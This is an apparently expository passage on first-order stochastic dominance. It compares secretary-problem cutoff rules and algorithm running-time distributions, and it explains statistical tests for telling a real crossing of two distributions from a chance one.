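On a QQ plot with search times for cutoff 37 on the horizontal axis, the points rise from near (38, 11) with a slope of about 10/37 until the horizontal coordinate reaches 100, then rise vertically to (100, 100). No point is above the line of equality, as dominance in search time requires.

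Demers (2018), in *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems*, points out that the median number of interviews is twice the number of candidates rejected at the start, as long as the pool is large enough. The mean is the sum of P(T > t) for t from 0 to 99, which is r(1 + 1/r + … + 1/99). This gives 33.5 interviews for cutoff 10 and 74.1 for cutoff 37. Seong (2025), in *Heuristic Solutions for the Best Secretary Problem*, simulated rules with cutoffs near 37 for 100 candidates and found averages of about 74 to 75 interviews.

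Cutoff 10 also dominates statewise, so it never takes longer than cutoff 37 on the same sequence of candidates. Suppose two employers, one with each cutoff, meet the same candidates in the same order. With probability 10/37, the best of the first 37 candidates is among the first 10. Both employers then hold out for someone better than that candidate, and they hire the same person. Otherwise, the employer with cutoff 10 hires one of candidates 11 to 37, before the other employer is willing to hire anyone. The same reasoning applies to any two cutoffs, so an employer who cared only about speed would hire the first candidate.

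### Who gets the job

The formula for the search time also gives the chance of hiring the best candidate. The best candidate is in position i with probability 1/100. If i is greater than r, the employer hires them whenever the search is still going after i − 1 interviews, which has probability r/(i − 1). Adding up the positions gives

P(best) = (r/100) × (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/99).

The chance of success is 0.235 for cutoff 10 and 0.371 for cutoff 37. *Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (Sánchez Galán, 2026) derives the formula and a simple test for the best cutoff. Raising the cutoff from r to r + 1 increases the chance of success if the sum 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/99 is more than 1. The sum is 1.003 when it starts from 1/37, so 37 is better than 36, but it falls to 0.976 when it starts from 1/38, so 38 is worse than 37.

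An employer who would also be happy with the second- or third-best candidate needs the distribution of the hired candidate's rank. *What Do Our Choices Say About Our Preferences?* (Grining, Klonowski and Sulkowska, 2020) gives a formula for the chance that the optimal rule selects the k-th best candidate, and the same counting works for any cutoff. Adding these chances from the best candidate down to the k-th gives the probability of hiring someone who is k-th best or better.

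| Hired candidate is in the | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 37 |
|---|---|---|
| top 1 | 0.235 | 0.371 |
| top 2 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| top 3 | 0.483 | 0.575 |
| top 5 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| top 6 | 0.673 | 0.640 |
| top 10 | 0.797 | 0.663 |
| top 25 | 0.916 | 0.720 |
| top 50 | 0.949 | 0.813 |

The curves cross between the fifth and sixth ranks, so neither rule dominates in quality. Cutoff 37 is more likely to find one of the very best candidates. But it also has a 0.19 probability of leaving the employer with someone from the bottom half, compared with 0.05 for cutoff 10.

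The bad results come almost entirely from searches that run out of candidates. The employer rejects the first r candidates, and the best of all 100 is among them with probability r/100, which is 37% for cutoff 37 and 10% for cutoff 10. When that happens, nobody later can beat the best candidate, so the employer ends up with the last person, who is equally likely to have any rank from 2 to 100. About half of these last candidates are from the bottom half, which accounts for the figures of 0.19 and 0.05.

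Cutoff 37 has the better median rank (2, versus 4 for cutoff 10), but cutoff 10 has the better mean rank (9.6, versus 20.0 for cutoff 37). *The "Thirty-seven Percent Rule" and the Secretary Problem with Relative Ranks* (2015) shows that the cutoff with the best mean rank is about √n − 1, where n is the number of candidates. For 100 candidates that is 9, and 10 is almost as good. Demers describes a similar result by Bearden for employers who want the highest average quality when quality is uniformly distributed. Each of our two cutoffs is close to optimal for a reasonable goal.

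Cutoff 37 leads to the better hire more often when the two employers again meet the same candidates in the same order. They hire the same person 27% of the time. In another 46% of cases, they hire different people and the best candidate comes after the 37th interview, so the employer with cutoff 37 hires someone better than all of the first 37, including the other employer's choice. Cutoff 10 can lead to the better hire only in the remaining 27%, when the best candidate is in positions 11 to 37. In those cases, however, the employer with cutoff 37 takes the last candidate, who is often far worse.

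No other rule based on relative ranks can dominate cutoff 37 in quality, because any other rule has a lower chance of hiring the best candidate. But an employer can get a better average rank than a cutoff rule gives by first accepting only the best candidate so far, then also accepting the second best so far, and continuing to lower the standard. Demers reports that for large pools, the best rule of this kind achieves a mean rank of about 3.87.

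An employer who cares about both speed and quality cannot choose between the rules by dominance in speed alone. The employer could combine speed and quality into a single number, such as the value of the person hired minus the cost of the interviews, and compare the distributions of that number under each rule. The result of the comparison may then depend on the cost of an interview.

### A search with no upper limit

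The distribution functions of two running times can cross even in a simple case. Suppose a random search succeeds with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of earlier steps, and another procedure always takes 8 steps. The random search takes 5 steps on average, with a median of 4, but it takes longer than the fixed procedure with probability 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168, the probability that its first 8 steps all fail.

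Every quantile of the fixed procedure is 8, so with that procedure on the horizontal axis, all the points in the QQ plot are on a vertical line at 8. This line crosses the line of equality at (8, 8). The points below the crossing cover 79% of the quantile levels, and those above it cover 17%. The other 4% are at the crossing, where the random search also takes exactly 8 steps.

Making the random search faster doesn't remove the crossing. If it succeeded with probability 0.5 at each step, it would take 2 steps on average but would still need more than 8 in about one run in 256. More generally, a search with no upper limit on its running time can't dominate a procedure that always finishes by a fixed time. The crossing matters if a late answer would do serious harm, but hardly matters if the user will run the search thousands of times and cares only about the total time.

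The running-time distribution functions of two random searches of this kind never cross. If one search succeeds with probability 0.3 at each step and the other with probability 0.2, their chances of still running after t steps are 0.7ᵗ and 0.8ᵗ. The first is smaller for every t ≥ 1, so the search with the higher success rate dominates.

### Running-time distributions

A Las Vegas algorithm is a randomized algorithm that always gives correct answers but whose running time varies between runs on the same problem. Many programs that solve puzzles, plan routes or schedule work are of this type. Hoos and Stützle (2013), in *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, argue that researchers should report the whole distribution of running times for a given problem. Collecting this distribution takes no more runs than getting a stable estimate of the mean.

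Running times show how much a summary can leave out. Suppose an algorithm's running time has a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and a user wants to know how long to allow for a 99% chance of an answer. A user who knows only the mean must allow 10,000 seconds to guarantee that chance. One who also knows the standard deviation needs about 1,100 seconds, and one who knows the distribution is exponential needs about 460.

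Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle, in a draft chapter titled *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms*, define "probabilistic domination" as first-order dominance between two algorithms' running times on the same problem. They check for it by overlaying the CDFs.

The example is lin318, a travelling-salesman problem from a public library of test cases. The task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. One algorithm, iterated local search, repeatedly disturbs a single route and improves it. The other, Max-Min Ant System, works with a population of routes. The running time is the time an algorithm needs to find an optimal route.

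The two curves cross between 20 and 30 seconds of computing time. Iterated local search is more likely to have finished at any given time before the crossing, and Max-Min Ant System at any given time after it. The ant system has practically no chance of finishing within 10 seconds, while iterated local search occasionally finishes after only 0.2 seconds. Hoos and Stützle attribute part of this difference to the ant system's extra work of maintaining many routes. Both algorithms eventually found an optimal route in every run, so comparing final success rates would have shown no difference. The choice between them depends on the time available.

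Some researchers instead compare algorithms by the chance that one finishes before the other. Ribeiro, Rosseti and Vallejos calculate this in *Exploiting run time distributions to compare sequential and parallel stochastic local search* for two algorithms that decide where to place copies of data in a network. In independent runs, one algorithm finishes first 62% of the time on a problem with 25 servers and 85% of the time on one with 50. As with payoffs, a high chance of finishing first doesn't establish dominance. The random search with a success rate of 0.2 finishes before the 8-step procedure 79% of the time, but neither dominates because the distribution functions of their running times cross.

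### Runs that never finish

Some algorithms get stuck and never find a solution, and researchers usually stop long runs at a cutoff time anyway. Comparing only the successful runs can make one program seem to dominate another when it doesn't. Suppose one program finds the answer after 5 seconds in 60% of runs and otherwise gets stuck forever, while a second program always takes 20 seconds. If a researcher drops the stuck runs, the first program seems to take 5 seconds every time and to dominate the second. With those runs included, the second program is more likely to have finished by any given time from 20 seconds onward, so the first does not dominate it.

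We should treat a stuck run as having an infinite running time. The CDF at time t is still the share of all runs that have finished by t, but it levels off at 0.6 instead of reaching 1. The definition of dominance still applies because we can compare the probability of finishing by each time, even though the mean running time is infinite. Quantiles at levels up to 0.6 are 5 seconds, and higher quantiles are infinite.

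If the researcher stops every run at 100 seconds, an unfinished run shows only that the running time is more than 100 seconds. Suppose A finishes 90% of its runs by then and B finishes 60%. Between quantile levels 0.6 and 0.9, A's time is at most 100 seconds and B's is longer, so A is faster there even though B's exact quantiles are unknown. Above 0.9, both times are unknown and either algorithm could be faster. A crossing before the cutoff therefore rules out dominance whatever happens later, but if there is none, a crossing could still occur after the cutoff.

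*Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* gives a rule of thumb for deciding whether an algorithm is stuck. If the researcher multiplies the cutoff time by 10 to 100 and the success rate doesn't rise, the rate has probably reached its limit. In 1,000 runs on lin318, one version of the ant system found no new solutions between 26 and 10,000 seconds. A version with one crucial difference succeeded in all 1,000 of its runs. The paper calls the first result strong evidence that the algorithm can get stuck forever, but not proof, since any finite test could have ended too soon.

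Many researchers estimate a mean running time from incomplete data by adding the average time of the successful runs to the cutoff time multiplied by the ratio of failures to successes. For the program that succeeds 60% of the time, this gives 5 + (40/60) × 100 = 71.7 seconds with a 100-second cutoff, but 11.7 seconds with a 10-second cutoff. The estimates differ because the formula describes a program that restarts each time it reaches the cutoff, so each cutoff defines a different decision rule. None of these rules is the original program, whose mean running time is infinite.

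Restarting can improve a search algorithm. Hoos and Stützle compare two algorithms on a logical satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false values makes a formula true. The first algorithm succeeds quickly or not at all, and its success rate levels off at about 9%. The second algorithm's success rate keeps rising and overtakes the first's at about 120 steps. Restarting the first algorithm about every 57 steps stops its success rate from levelling off and makes it about 24% faster than the second, which it then dominates.

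In another comparison by Hoos and Stützle, restarting does not produce dominance. Without restarts, the curves cross at about 420 steps, and one algorithm levels off at a success rate of about 8%. Restarting that algorithm every 170 steps keeps it ahead until about 500 steps. After that the other algorithm is better, so they suggest switching to it at that point.

*Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (2022) treats a run's cutoff time as random and defines preferences between algorithms for each distribution of that time. Dominance is useful here when nobody knows the cutoff. If A is at least as likely as B to finish by every possible cutoff, it is also at least as likely to finish by a random one, provided the cutoff is independent of both running times. If the curves cross, the comparison depends on which cutoffs are likely.

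### Combining results from different problems

So far we have compared each pair of algorithms on a single problem. Tests usually cover many problems, and combining all the running times into one distribution for each algorithm can make the distributions cross even if they don't cross on any single problem. For example, suppose A takes 10 seconds on an easy problem and 60 on a hard one, while B takes 20 and 50. A dominates on the easy problem and B on the hard one. If the two problems are equally common, the combined distributions cross, because A is more likely to finish within 10 seconds and B is more likely to finish within 50.

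Combining can also hide crossings. In the next example, each algorithm has two equally likely running times on each problem.

| | Algorithm A, seconds | Algorithm B, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | 10 or 40 | 20 or 30 |
| Second problem | 20 or 30 | 15 or 45 |
| Both combined | 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 15, 20, 30 or 45 |

Neither algorithm dominates on either problem, because on each problem the algorithm with the shortest time also has the longest. But A dominates in the combined data. When both sets of times are sorted, each of A's times is no longer than the corresponding time for B, and A's shortest and longest times are both shorter than B's. The last row alone doesn't show that B is the safer choice on the first problem.

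If A dominates B on every problem, it also dominates in the combined data, as long as both algorithms face the same mix of problems. This is because averaging preserves dominance, as it did for states of nature. If the mixes differ, A may no longer dominate. Suppose A takes 10 seconds on easy problems and 50 on hard ones, and B takes 20 and 60. If 80% of A's problems are hard but only 20% of B's are, A's median time is 50 seconds and B's is 20, even though A is faster on both types. *Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* recommends testing all algorithms on the same set of problems for this reason.

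Hoos and Stützle found a misleading pattern of this kind when they ran an algorithm called WSAT on 100 random satisfiability problems. On a single problem, WSAT's running time is close to exponentially distributed. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so restarting neither helps nor hurts. Restarting after about 750 steps would not have made any individual problem faster to solve, but it looked like the best policy in the combined distribution for all 100 problems because the many easy problems took priority over the hard ones.

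The combined distribution is the right one to use if the user must choose an algorithm before knowing which problem will come up and the test problems have the same mix as the real ones. In that case, the crossing in the example where A takes 10 or 60 seconds and B takes 20 or 50 reflects a real trade-off between the algorithms. If the user can recognize the type of problem first, they can use A on easy problems and B on hard ones. This third rule takes 10 or 50 seconds, so it dominates both A and B.

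*Empirical Analysis of SLS Algorithms* recommends sorting the test problems into those where A dominates, those where B dominates, and those where the curves cross. The group sizes are more informative than a single combined curve or a list of medians. In another test, of 100 random 300-city travelling-salesman problems, iterated local search had a lower median time than an ant algorithm on most problems, but the medians alone do not show how many of those problems it dominated on.

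### Where dominance does hold

Proofs about running times often use dominance to compare an algorithm with a slower process that is easier to analyze. Doerr (2019), in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination*, recommends this method for evolutionary algorithms, which make random changes to a solution and keep the better results. Doerr says the longer running time "dominates", the opposite of the usage here, so the results below reverse Doerr's terms.

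The method divides the search into levels of increasing quality. Suppose that an algorithm never falls back to a lower level and that at each step it moves up from level i with probability at least pᵢ, whatever happened before. Its chance of still being at that level after t more steps is then at most (1 − pᵢ)ᵗ. This bound is the chance that the random search in the earlier example, with pᵢ in place of 0.2, is still waiting after t steps. That search's waiting time has a geometric distribution, so the algorithm's waiting time at each level is at least as good as a geometric one in the sense of first-order dominance.

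The total running time is the sum of the waiting times, which may depend on one another. Doerr handles this dependence with a lemma. If each wait is at least as good as its geometric counterpart, given any possible history of earlier waits, then the total is at least as good as a sum of independent geometric waits, in the sense of weak dominance. An older theorem with the same levels and probabilities gave only an upper bound on the mean, 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ and so on up to the last level below the target.

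In a standard test case, an algorithm starts with a random string of n zeros and ones and must reach all ones. At each step, it flips each digit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it has at least as many ones as the old one. If i zeros remain, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718. The running time is therefore stochastically no larger than a sum of geometric waits with success probabilities 1/(en), 2/(en), and so on up to n/(en).

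For a string of 100 digits, the mean of this sum is about 1,410 steps. Doerr also uses the distribution to show that the chance of needing at least (1 + δ)en ln n steps is at most n^(−δ), for any δ ≥ 0. With n = 100 and δ = 1, the chance of needing more than about 2,504 steps is at most 1%. If we had only a bound on the mean, this chance could be more than half.

If longer runs never cost less, the utility theorem guarantees that a dominant algorithm's mean cost is no higher than that of the algorithm it dominates. Doerr points out that a lower mean running time does not guarantee this. If the cost is the square of the number of steps, the random search that averages 5 steps has a mean cost of 45, against 64 for the procedure that always takes 8. If the cost is the cube, the means are 605 and 512, so the fixed procedure has the lower mean cost.

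These proofs succeed because the researcher chooses a comparison process that is no faster at any stage. Two competing algorithms are rarely related this way, since one often gains an early advantage by doing something that slows it down later. But dominance can also hold between processes that nobody designed for the purpose. Doerr gives a short proof of an earlier result by Witt about a broad class of evolutionary algorithms. On any problem with a single best solution, such an algorithm's running time is at least as long, at every quantile, as that of a simple algorithm on the all-ones problem.

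Researchers still use this method to prove both upper and lower bounds on running times. Two 2025 papers apply it to NSGA-III, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several competing goals. *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* compares parts of the algorithm's running time with slower sums of geometric waiting times to prove an upper bound on the time it takes to finish. *Towards a Rigorous Understanding of the Population Dynamics of the NSGA-III* uses a faster sum to prove a lower bound on the average time it takes to reach a certain stage.

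## Telling a real crossing from a chance one

When we know two rules' output distributions exactly, as in the betting and hiring examples, we also know whether their quantile-quantile curve crosses the line of equality. When we have only a sample of runs, the plot can stay on one side of the line although the true curve crosses it, or cross the line although one rule dominates. In this section, higher results are better, and runs of the two rules are independent unless they share random seeds.

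### Plots that fall on one side by chance

Suppose rules A and B have the same continuous output distribution, so neither is better, and a researcher runs each rule n times. The researcher sorts all 2n results from lowest to highest and records only which rule produced each one. With two runs of each, for example, BABA means that B gave the lowest and third-lowest results. All C(2n, n) sequences of n As and n Bs are equally likely, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n places out of 2n.

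The sequence traces a path that starts and ends at height 0, rising by one at each B and falling by one at each A. The i-th point of the QQ plot is above the line if the i-th lowest A is higher than the i-th lowest B, which means at least i Bs come before the i-th A. All n points are therefore above the line exactly when the path never goes below 0.

It is easier to count the paths that do go below 0. Take such a path, find the first moment at which it reaches −1, and reverse every later step, so that rises become falls and falls become rises. The new path ends at −2 instead of 0. Any path that ends at −2 must pass through −1, so reversing its later steps leads back to exactly one original path. The number of paths that go below 0 therefore equals the number that end at −2, which have n + 1 falls and n − 1 rises. There are C(2n, n + 1) of these, and

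C(2n, n + 1) / C(2n, n) = n/(n + 1).

The remaining paths, a share of 1/(n + 1), put every point above the line. By symmetry, the same share puts every point below it, so the chance that all the points are on one side is 2/(n + 1).

| Runs of each rule | Chance that identical rules give a one-sided plot |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

In the earlier five-run example, all the points were above the line. If the two rules were identical, all the points would still fall on one side or the other a third of the time.

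A plot with nearly all its points on one side is weaker evidence still. If the two distributions are the same and each rule is run n times, the number of points above the line is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so with 100 runs, at least 95 points fall on the same side 12% of the time. Statisticians call this count Galton's rank order statistic, and *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order* (del Barrio, 2018) describes its behaviour as complex when the distributions differ.

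### Crossings that samples miss or invent

The figure of 2% for 100 runs applies only to identical rules. If the rules differ and cross far out in a tail, a one-sided plot is much more likely. In the normal example that crosses at the 0.6th percentile, 100 runs of each rule give on average only 0.6 results per rule beyond the crossing. About 1,600 runs of each would give 10, which is still too few to show which rule is worse there, because the two CDFs are almost equal. Even if the best threshold to examine were known in advance, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 60,000 runs of each rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

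Samples can also show crossings that the true distributions don't have. Suppose payoffs are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 2 under A and 1 under B, so that A dominates. The lowest of n results from each rule is also exponentially distributed, with mean 2/n for A and 1/n for B. The chance that A's lowest result is below B's is 1/3 for every n, so at least a third of sample plots will have a point on the wrong side. Extra runs only make the false crossing smaller and move it closer to zero.

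### Confidence bands

A researcher can draw a confidence band around the plot to show how far the true curve might be from the sample. The band must be simultaneous, meaning that it has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true curve at every quantile level at once. Separate 95% intervals for each level are too narrow, because a researcher looking for crossings checks every level. With 20 independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is 64%. Intervals for neighbouring quantiles are not independent, so the actual chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

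One way to build a band is to start from the CDFs. With 100 runs of a rule, a standard bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives at least a 97.5% chance that the true CDF is within 0.148 of the sample CDF at every threshold. The two rules' chances of failure add up to at most 5%, so both bands hold together with probability at least 95%. *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) adds failure chances in this way and shows how to turn CDF bands into bands for the quantiles and for the differences between them. *Network and Panel Quantile Effects Via Distribution Regression* (2018) describes the step from CDF bands to quantile bands as a rotation and a flip, which preserve coverage.

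The upper bound on a CDF gives the lower bound on the quantile, and the lower bound gives the upper bound. For the median, the lower bound is the sample quantile at level 0.5 − 0.148 = 0.352, which is the 36th lowest of 100 results. The upper bound is the sample quantile at level 0.648, the 65th lowest. Suppose these results are 52 and 61 for rule A, and 40 and 49 for rule B. On the QQ plot, the true point for the median is then in a rectangle that runs from 40 to 49 horizontally and 52 to 61 vertically. The whole rectangle is above the line of equality, so A's median is 3 to 21 higher than B's.

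Each quantile level has one such rectangle. If one rectangle is entirely above the line and another is entirely below it, the data support a real crossing. If some are entirely above the line and the rest straddle it, B does not dominate A, but A might dominate B or the curves might cross. If all the rectangles straddle the line, the sample is too small to draw a conclusion.

In this example, the rectangles always straddle the line at levels below 0.148, because a CDF band of that width leaves the lowest quantiles with no lower bound unless the payoffs have a known minimum. The same thing happens at the top. *Asymptotic Distribution and Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Ratios of Quantile Functions* (2017) describes a band whose width instead depends on how densely the results are packed near each quantile. This requires estimating the density, which is hard where results are rare and impossible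 where many are tied. Inverting the CDF bands requires no density estimate, and *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) uses this method to compare the quantiles of outcomes under two treatments.

We can also read the CDF bands directly. We can refute the claim that A dominates B if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound at even one threshold. To show that A dominates B on some range, we need A's upper bound to be below B's lower bound at every threshold in that range. The two conditions are easy to mix up. Arnold and colleagues point out that one published test of dominance rejects only if the bands are apart at every threshold, so it has no power to detect a crossing.

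### Tests that assume dominance

Most significance tests start from the null hypothesis that A weakly dominates B, and reject it only if the data contradict it strongly enough. The best-known test uses the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = the largest value of F̂_A(x) − F̂_B(x) over all x,

where F̂_A and F̂_B are the sample CDFs. A large D is evidence against dominance.

The threshold for D depends on how large D can get by chance. Under the null hypothesis, the worst case is that the two distributions are identical, because any real advantage for A tends to reduce D. For identical continuous distributions, the path argument gives the exact probability that D is at least k/n. This happens when the path falls to −k or lower, and reversing the steps after the path first reaches −k shows that the probability is C(2n, n + k)/C(2n, n). Arnold and colleagues credit the exact distribution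 to Gnedenko and Korolyuk (1951).

With 100 runs of each rule, identical rules give a D of 0.17 or more with probability 5.6%, and 0.18 or more with probability 3.9%. The usual approximation for the 5% critical value is √(ln 20/n), or 0.173 for n = 100. A researcher therefore rejects dominance if A's sample CDF is more than about 17 percentage points above B's at some threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works best for differences near the middle of the distributions. In *Tests for First-Order Stochastic Dominance*, Ledwina and Wyłupek compared it with tests that give more weight to the tails. They used nine pairs of distributions for which dominance fails, adjusted so that one of the weighted tests would detect the failure 65–70% of the time, and drew 5,000 results from each distribution. At the 1% level, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the failure about 80–87% of the time for three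 pairs that differed near the middle. For four pairs that differed in a tail, it detected the failure 50%, 20%, 13% and 0.1% of the time. A version of the statistic that divides each gap by √(H(1 − H)), where H is the CDF of the combined sample, detected the failure 65–70% of the time for every pair.

In the normal example that crosses at the 0.6th percentile, the crossing is even harder to tell from a chance one. It takes about 10 million runs of each rule for the critical value to shrink to the size of the gap beyond that crossing.

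The figure of 0.173 also assumes that there are no ties. When there are, identical rules produce a D that large less than 5% of the time, so the test is too cautious. Resampling methods estimate the critical value from the data instead. Barrett and Donald (2003), in *Consistent Tests for Stochastic Dominance*, propose several, mainly for higher orders of dominance. Lee and Whang (2024), in *PySDTest*, a guide to a software package for these tests, explain three of them:

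- Pool the results of both rules and repeatedly draw two new samples from the pool. Any gap between the new samples is due to chance.
- Redraw each rule's results from its own sample, and subtract the original gap at each threshold before finding the largest one.
- Keep the original results but multiply each one's contribution to the sample CDF, measured from its average, by a random number from a standard normal distribution.

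Each method simulates the statistic many times as if the two rules were identical and takes the 95th percentile as the critical value. This can make the test too cautious when A is far ahead at most thresholds and slightly behind at a few, because the critical value reflects chance variation at all the thresholds. A later method by Linton, Song and Whang gains power by concentrating on the thresholds where the two curves seem to touch.

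Linton, Maasoumi and Whang (2003), in *Consistent Testing for Stochastic Dominance under General Sampling Schemes*, use subsampling. For two rules, their null hypothesis is that either rule dominates the other, and the alternative is that neither does. To compute the statistic, the researcher finds the largest value of F̂_A − F̂_B and the largest value of F̂_B − F̂_A, takes the smaller of the two, and multiplies it by the square root of the number of runs. The researcher then computes the same statistic for every block of, say, 100 consecutive runs out of 1,000, and uses the 95th percentile of the block values as the critical value. If the curves truly cross, the statistic grows with the square root of the number of runs, so its value for the full sample is about √10, or 3.2, times its typical value in a block. If one rule is strictly ahead everywhere that matters, the statistic stays small.

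### Testing in both directions

Failing to reject dominance does not establish it. In the normal example, a test with 100 runs of each rule will usually reject the claim that B dominates A, because the largest gap in A's favour is 0.23. It will almost never reject the claim that A dominates B, because B's advantage is so small. A researcher who treats the unrejected claim as proven will wrongly conclude that A dominates B.

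| Claim that A dominates B | Claim that B dominates A | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Rejected | The curves cross, and neither rule dominates |
| Not rejected | Rejected | A may dominate, or the curves may cross |
| Rejected | Not rejected | B may dominate, or the curves may cross |
| Not rejected | Not rejected | The rules may be identical, one may dominate, or the curves may cross |

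Rejecting both dominance claims at the 5% level is good evidence of a crossing, and the researcher does not need a stricter level to allow for running two tests. If one rule does dominate, one of the claims is true, and the chance of rejecting it is at most 5%, so the chance of rejecting both is also at most 5%.

Even a crossing near the middle can take a large sample to confirm this way. The two athletic training programmes described earlier cross at the 25th percentile. Below the crossing, the new programme's CDF exceeds the old one's by at most 0.044, while beyond it the old one's exceeds the new one's by up to 0.17. The critical value falls to 0.044 only when each programme has nearly 1,600 athletes.

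### Testing for dominance itself

To show that A dominates, a researcher needs a test whose null hypothesis is that it does not. Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, develop this approach. They explain it with results that can take only three values, such as 0, 1 and 2. Both CDFs equal 1 at the highest value, so only two gaps matter:

d₁ = F_B(0) − F_A(0) and d₂ = F_B(1) − F_A(1).

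A dominates if neither gap is negative and at least one is positive. One significantly negative gap is enough to reject dominance, but rejecting non-dominance requires both gaps to be significantly positive.

Suppose 100 runs of each rule give sample gaps of 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04. Dividing each gap by its standard error gives t-statistics of 3.2 and 0.6. The second is well below 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data don't establish dominance, but they don't refute it either, because both gaps are positive. If A's second figure were 0.55 instead of 0.66, the t-statistics would be 3.2 and 2.2, and the researcher could conclude that A dominates.

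With more thresholds, the test statistic is the smallest t-statistic, which must exceed 1.645. Checking many thresholds does not raise the error rate. If A does not dominate, it has no advantage at some threshold, and the t-statistic there has at most about a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645. Requiring all the others to pass can only lower the chance of a false conclusion.

This test can never establish dominance over the full range of a continuous distribution. Both CDFs are 0 below the lowest possible result, so the gap between them must be tiny just above that point. The same problem appears in the sample. If A is ahead everywhere in a sample of N results from each rule, the lowest result belongs to B. At that threshold, F̂_B is 1/N and F̂_A is 0, so the t-statistic is √(N/(N − 1)), which is 1.005 for 100 runs and closer to 1 for a million. It never reaches 1.645, so the smallest t-statistic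 across thresholds can't either. Del Barrio calls validating dominance from two samples "non-viable" and instead measures how far the distributions depart from dominance, an approach related to tests of almost dominance.

Ties can solve the problem, because they put a substantial share of the probability on the lowest and highest results. In the die game, keeping the first roll only if it is 4 or more dominates always keeping it. The test is hardest to pass at thresholds 1 and 5, where the CDFs differ by only 1/12. With 500 games under each rule, the t-statistics would typically be about 4 and 3.3 at these thresholds and higher at the other three. A researcher could therefore establish dominance over the whole range without knowing the exact probabilities.

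For continuous results, Davidson and Duclos recommend testing dominance only on a range that leaves out the tails. The researcher can choose the range in advance for practical reasons, as in a study of poverty where everyone below a certain income may count as equally destitute. Alternatively, the researcher can look for the widest range on which the test rejects non-dominance. The ends of that range then depend on the sample, much like those of a confidence interval.

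Davidson and Duclos apply the test to household incomes in the United Kingdom and the United States around 2000, after taxes and transfers and adjusted for household size. At the 5% level, they could conclude that a smaller share of people fell below the poverty line in the United Kingdom than in the United States, for every poverty line from $1,550 to $5,577. This range excludes the very lowest incomes, even though the samples (25,000 observations from the United Kingdom and 49,600 from the United States) were far larger than those in most simulation studies.

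A bootstrap version of the test extends the range to $5,680. It draws new samples from the observed results but changes their probabilities slightly, so that the two CDFs touch at exactly one threshold. This imitates the case in which dominance only just fails. The adjustment matters most in small samples. In a simulation where dominance only just failed, with 128 results from one distribution and 91 from the other, the standard test at the 5% level wrongly found dominance 2.1% of the time and the bootstrap version 4.9%. The standard test's error rate was far below the nominal 5%, which means the test is too cautious and misses more cases of real dominance. When one distribution did dominate on the range, the standard test had very little power in samples of up to about 500, while the bootstrap version had some power in samples of 64.

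### Testing while the data arrive

All these tests require the researcher to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops at the first significant result has many chances to reject dominance wrongly. Arnold and colleagues simulated this with two identical distributions and three resampling tests, including the subsampling test of Linton, Maasoumi and Whang. The chance of at least one false rejection quickly passed 5% and kept rising with more runs.

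Their own test avoids this by turning the claim into a betting game. Suppose someone claims that A dominates B. A sceptic starts with 1 unit of money and picks a threshold x and a share λ of current wealth to stake. Then each rule runs once. If A's result is at most x and B's is above x, the sceptic wins an amount equal to the stake. If B's is at most x and A's is above x, the sceptic loses the stake. If both are on the same side of x, no money changes hands. Each pair of runs therefore multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

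1 + λ if only A's result is at most x, 1 − λ if only B's is, and 1 otherwise.

If A dominates B, A is no more likely than B to give a result of x or less, so the sceptic can't expect to gain from any bet. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore check after every pair of runs and reject dominance as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false rejection however long the game lasts.

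The best stake is the Kelly share, which here is (p − q)/(p + q), where p is the probability that the sceptic wins a bet and q the probability of losing it. For example, if p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, the sceptic wins 60% of the bets that are not ties and should stake 0.2 of current wealth, as with the biased coin. Wealth then grows by about 1% per pair and typically takes about 300 pairs to reach 20.

In practice the sceptic doesn't know p, q or the best threshold. Arnold and colleagues estimate the probabilities from earlier pairs and spread the money over many thresholds, with more on those where A has done worst against B so far. The sceptic can choose any bets but must fix them before seeing the next pair. If A does not dominate B, this method eventually rejects the claim with probability one, under mild conditions on how the bets are spread.

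In one simulation, the first distribution was uniform between 0 and 1, and the second was the same except that half of the results below 0.2 were replaced with 0. The betting test needed 116.7 pairs on average to reject the claim that the second distribution dominates the first. The fastest resampling test needed 126.0, even though it does not control errors when results are checked continuously.

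The advantage was larger over earlier tests that do allow continuous checking. These tests compare sample CDFs with a limit that shrinks over time. In a separate set of simulations on the same problem, the betting test took 113.0 pairs on average, while the best earlier test took 387.5 and the others took between about 1,550 and 3,800. When the two CDFs differed everywhere, the advantage over the best earlier test disappeared, with the betting test taking 30.2 pairs and a test that Darling and Robbins published in 1968 taking 29.0.

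Arnold and colleagues also apply the method to a dispute in baseball. In the 2020 World Series, a manager replaced the pitcher Blake Snell just before he faced the opposing batters for the third time. Many managers believe batters do better the third time they face the same pitcher. Snell's replacement immediately gave up two runs that lost the team the series. Dominance suits this question because a batter's possible results have a clear order (an out, a walk, a single, a double or triple, and a home run) but no agreed values.

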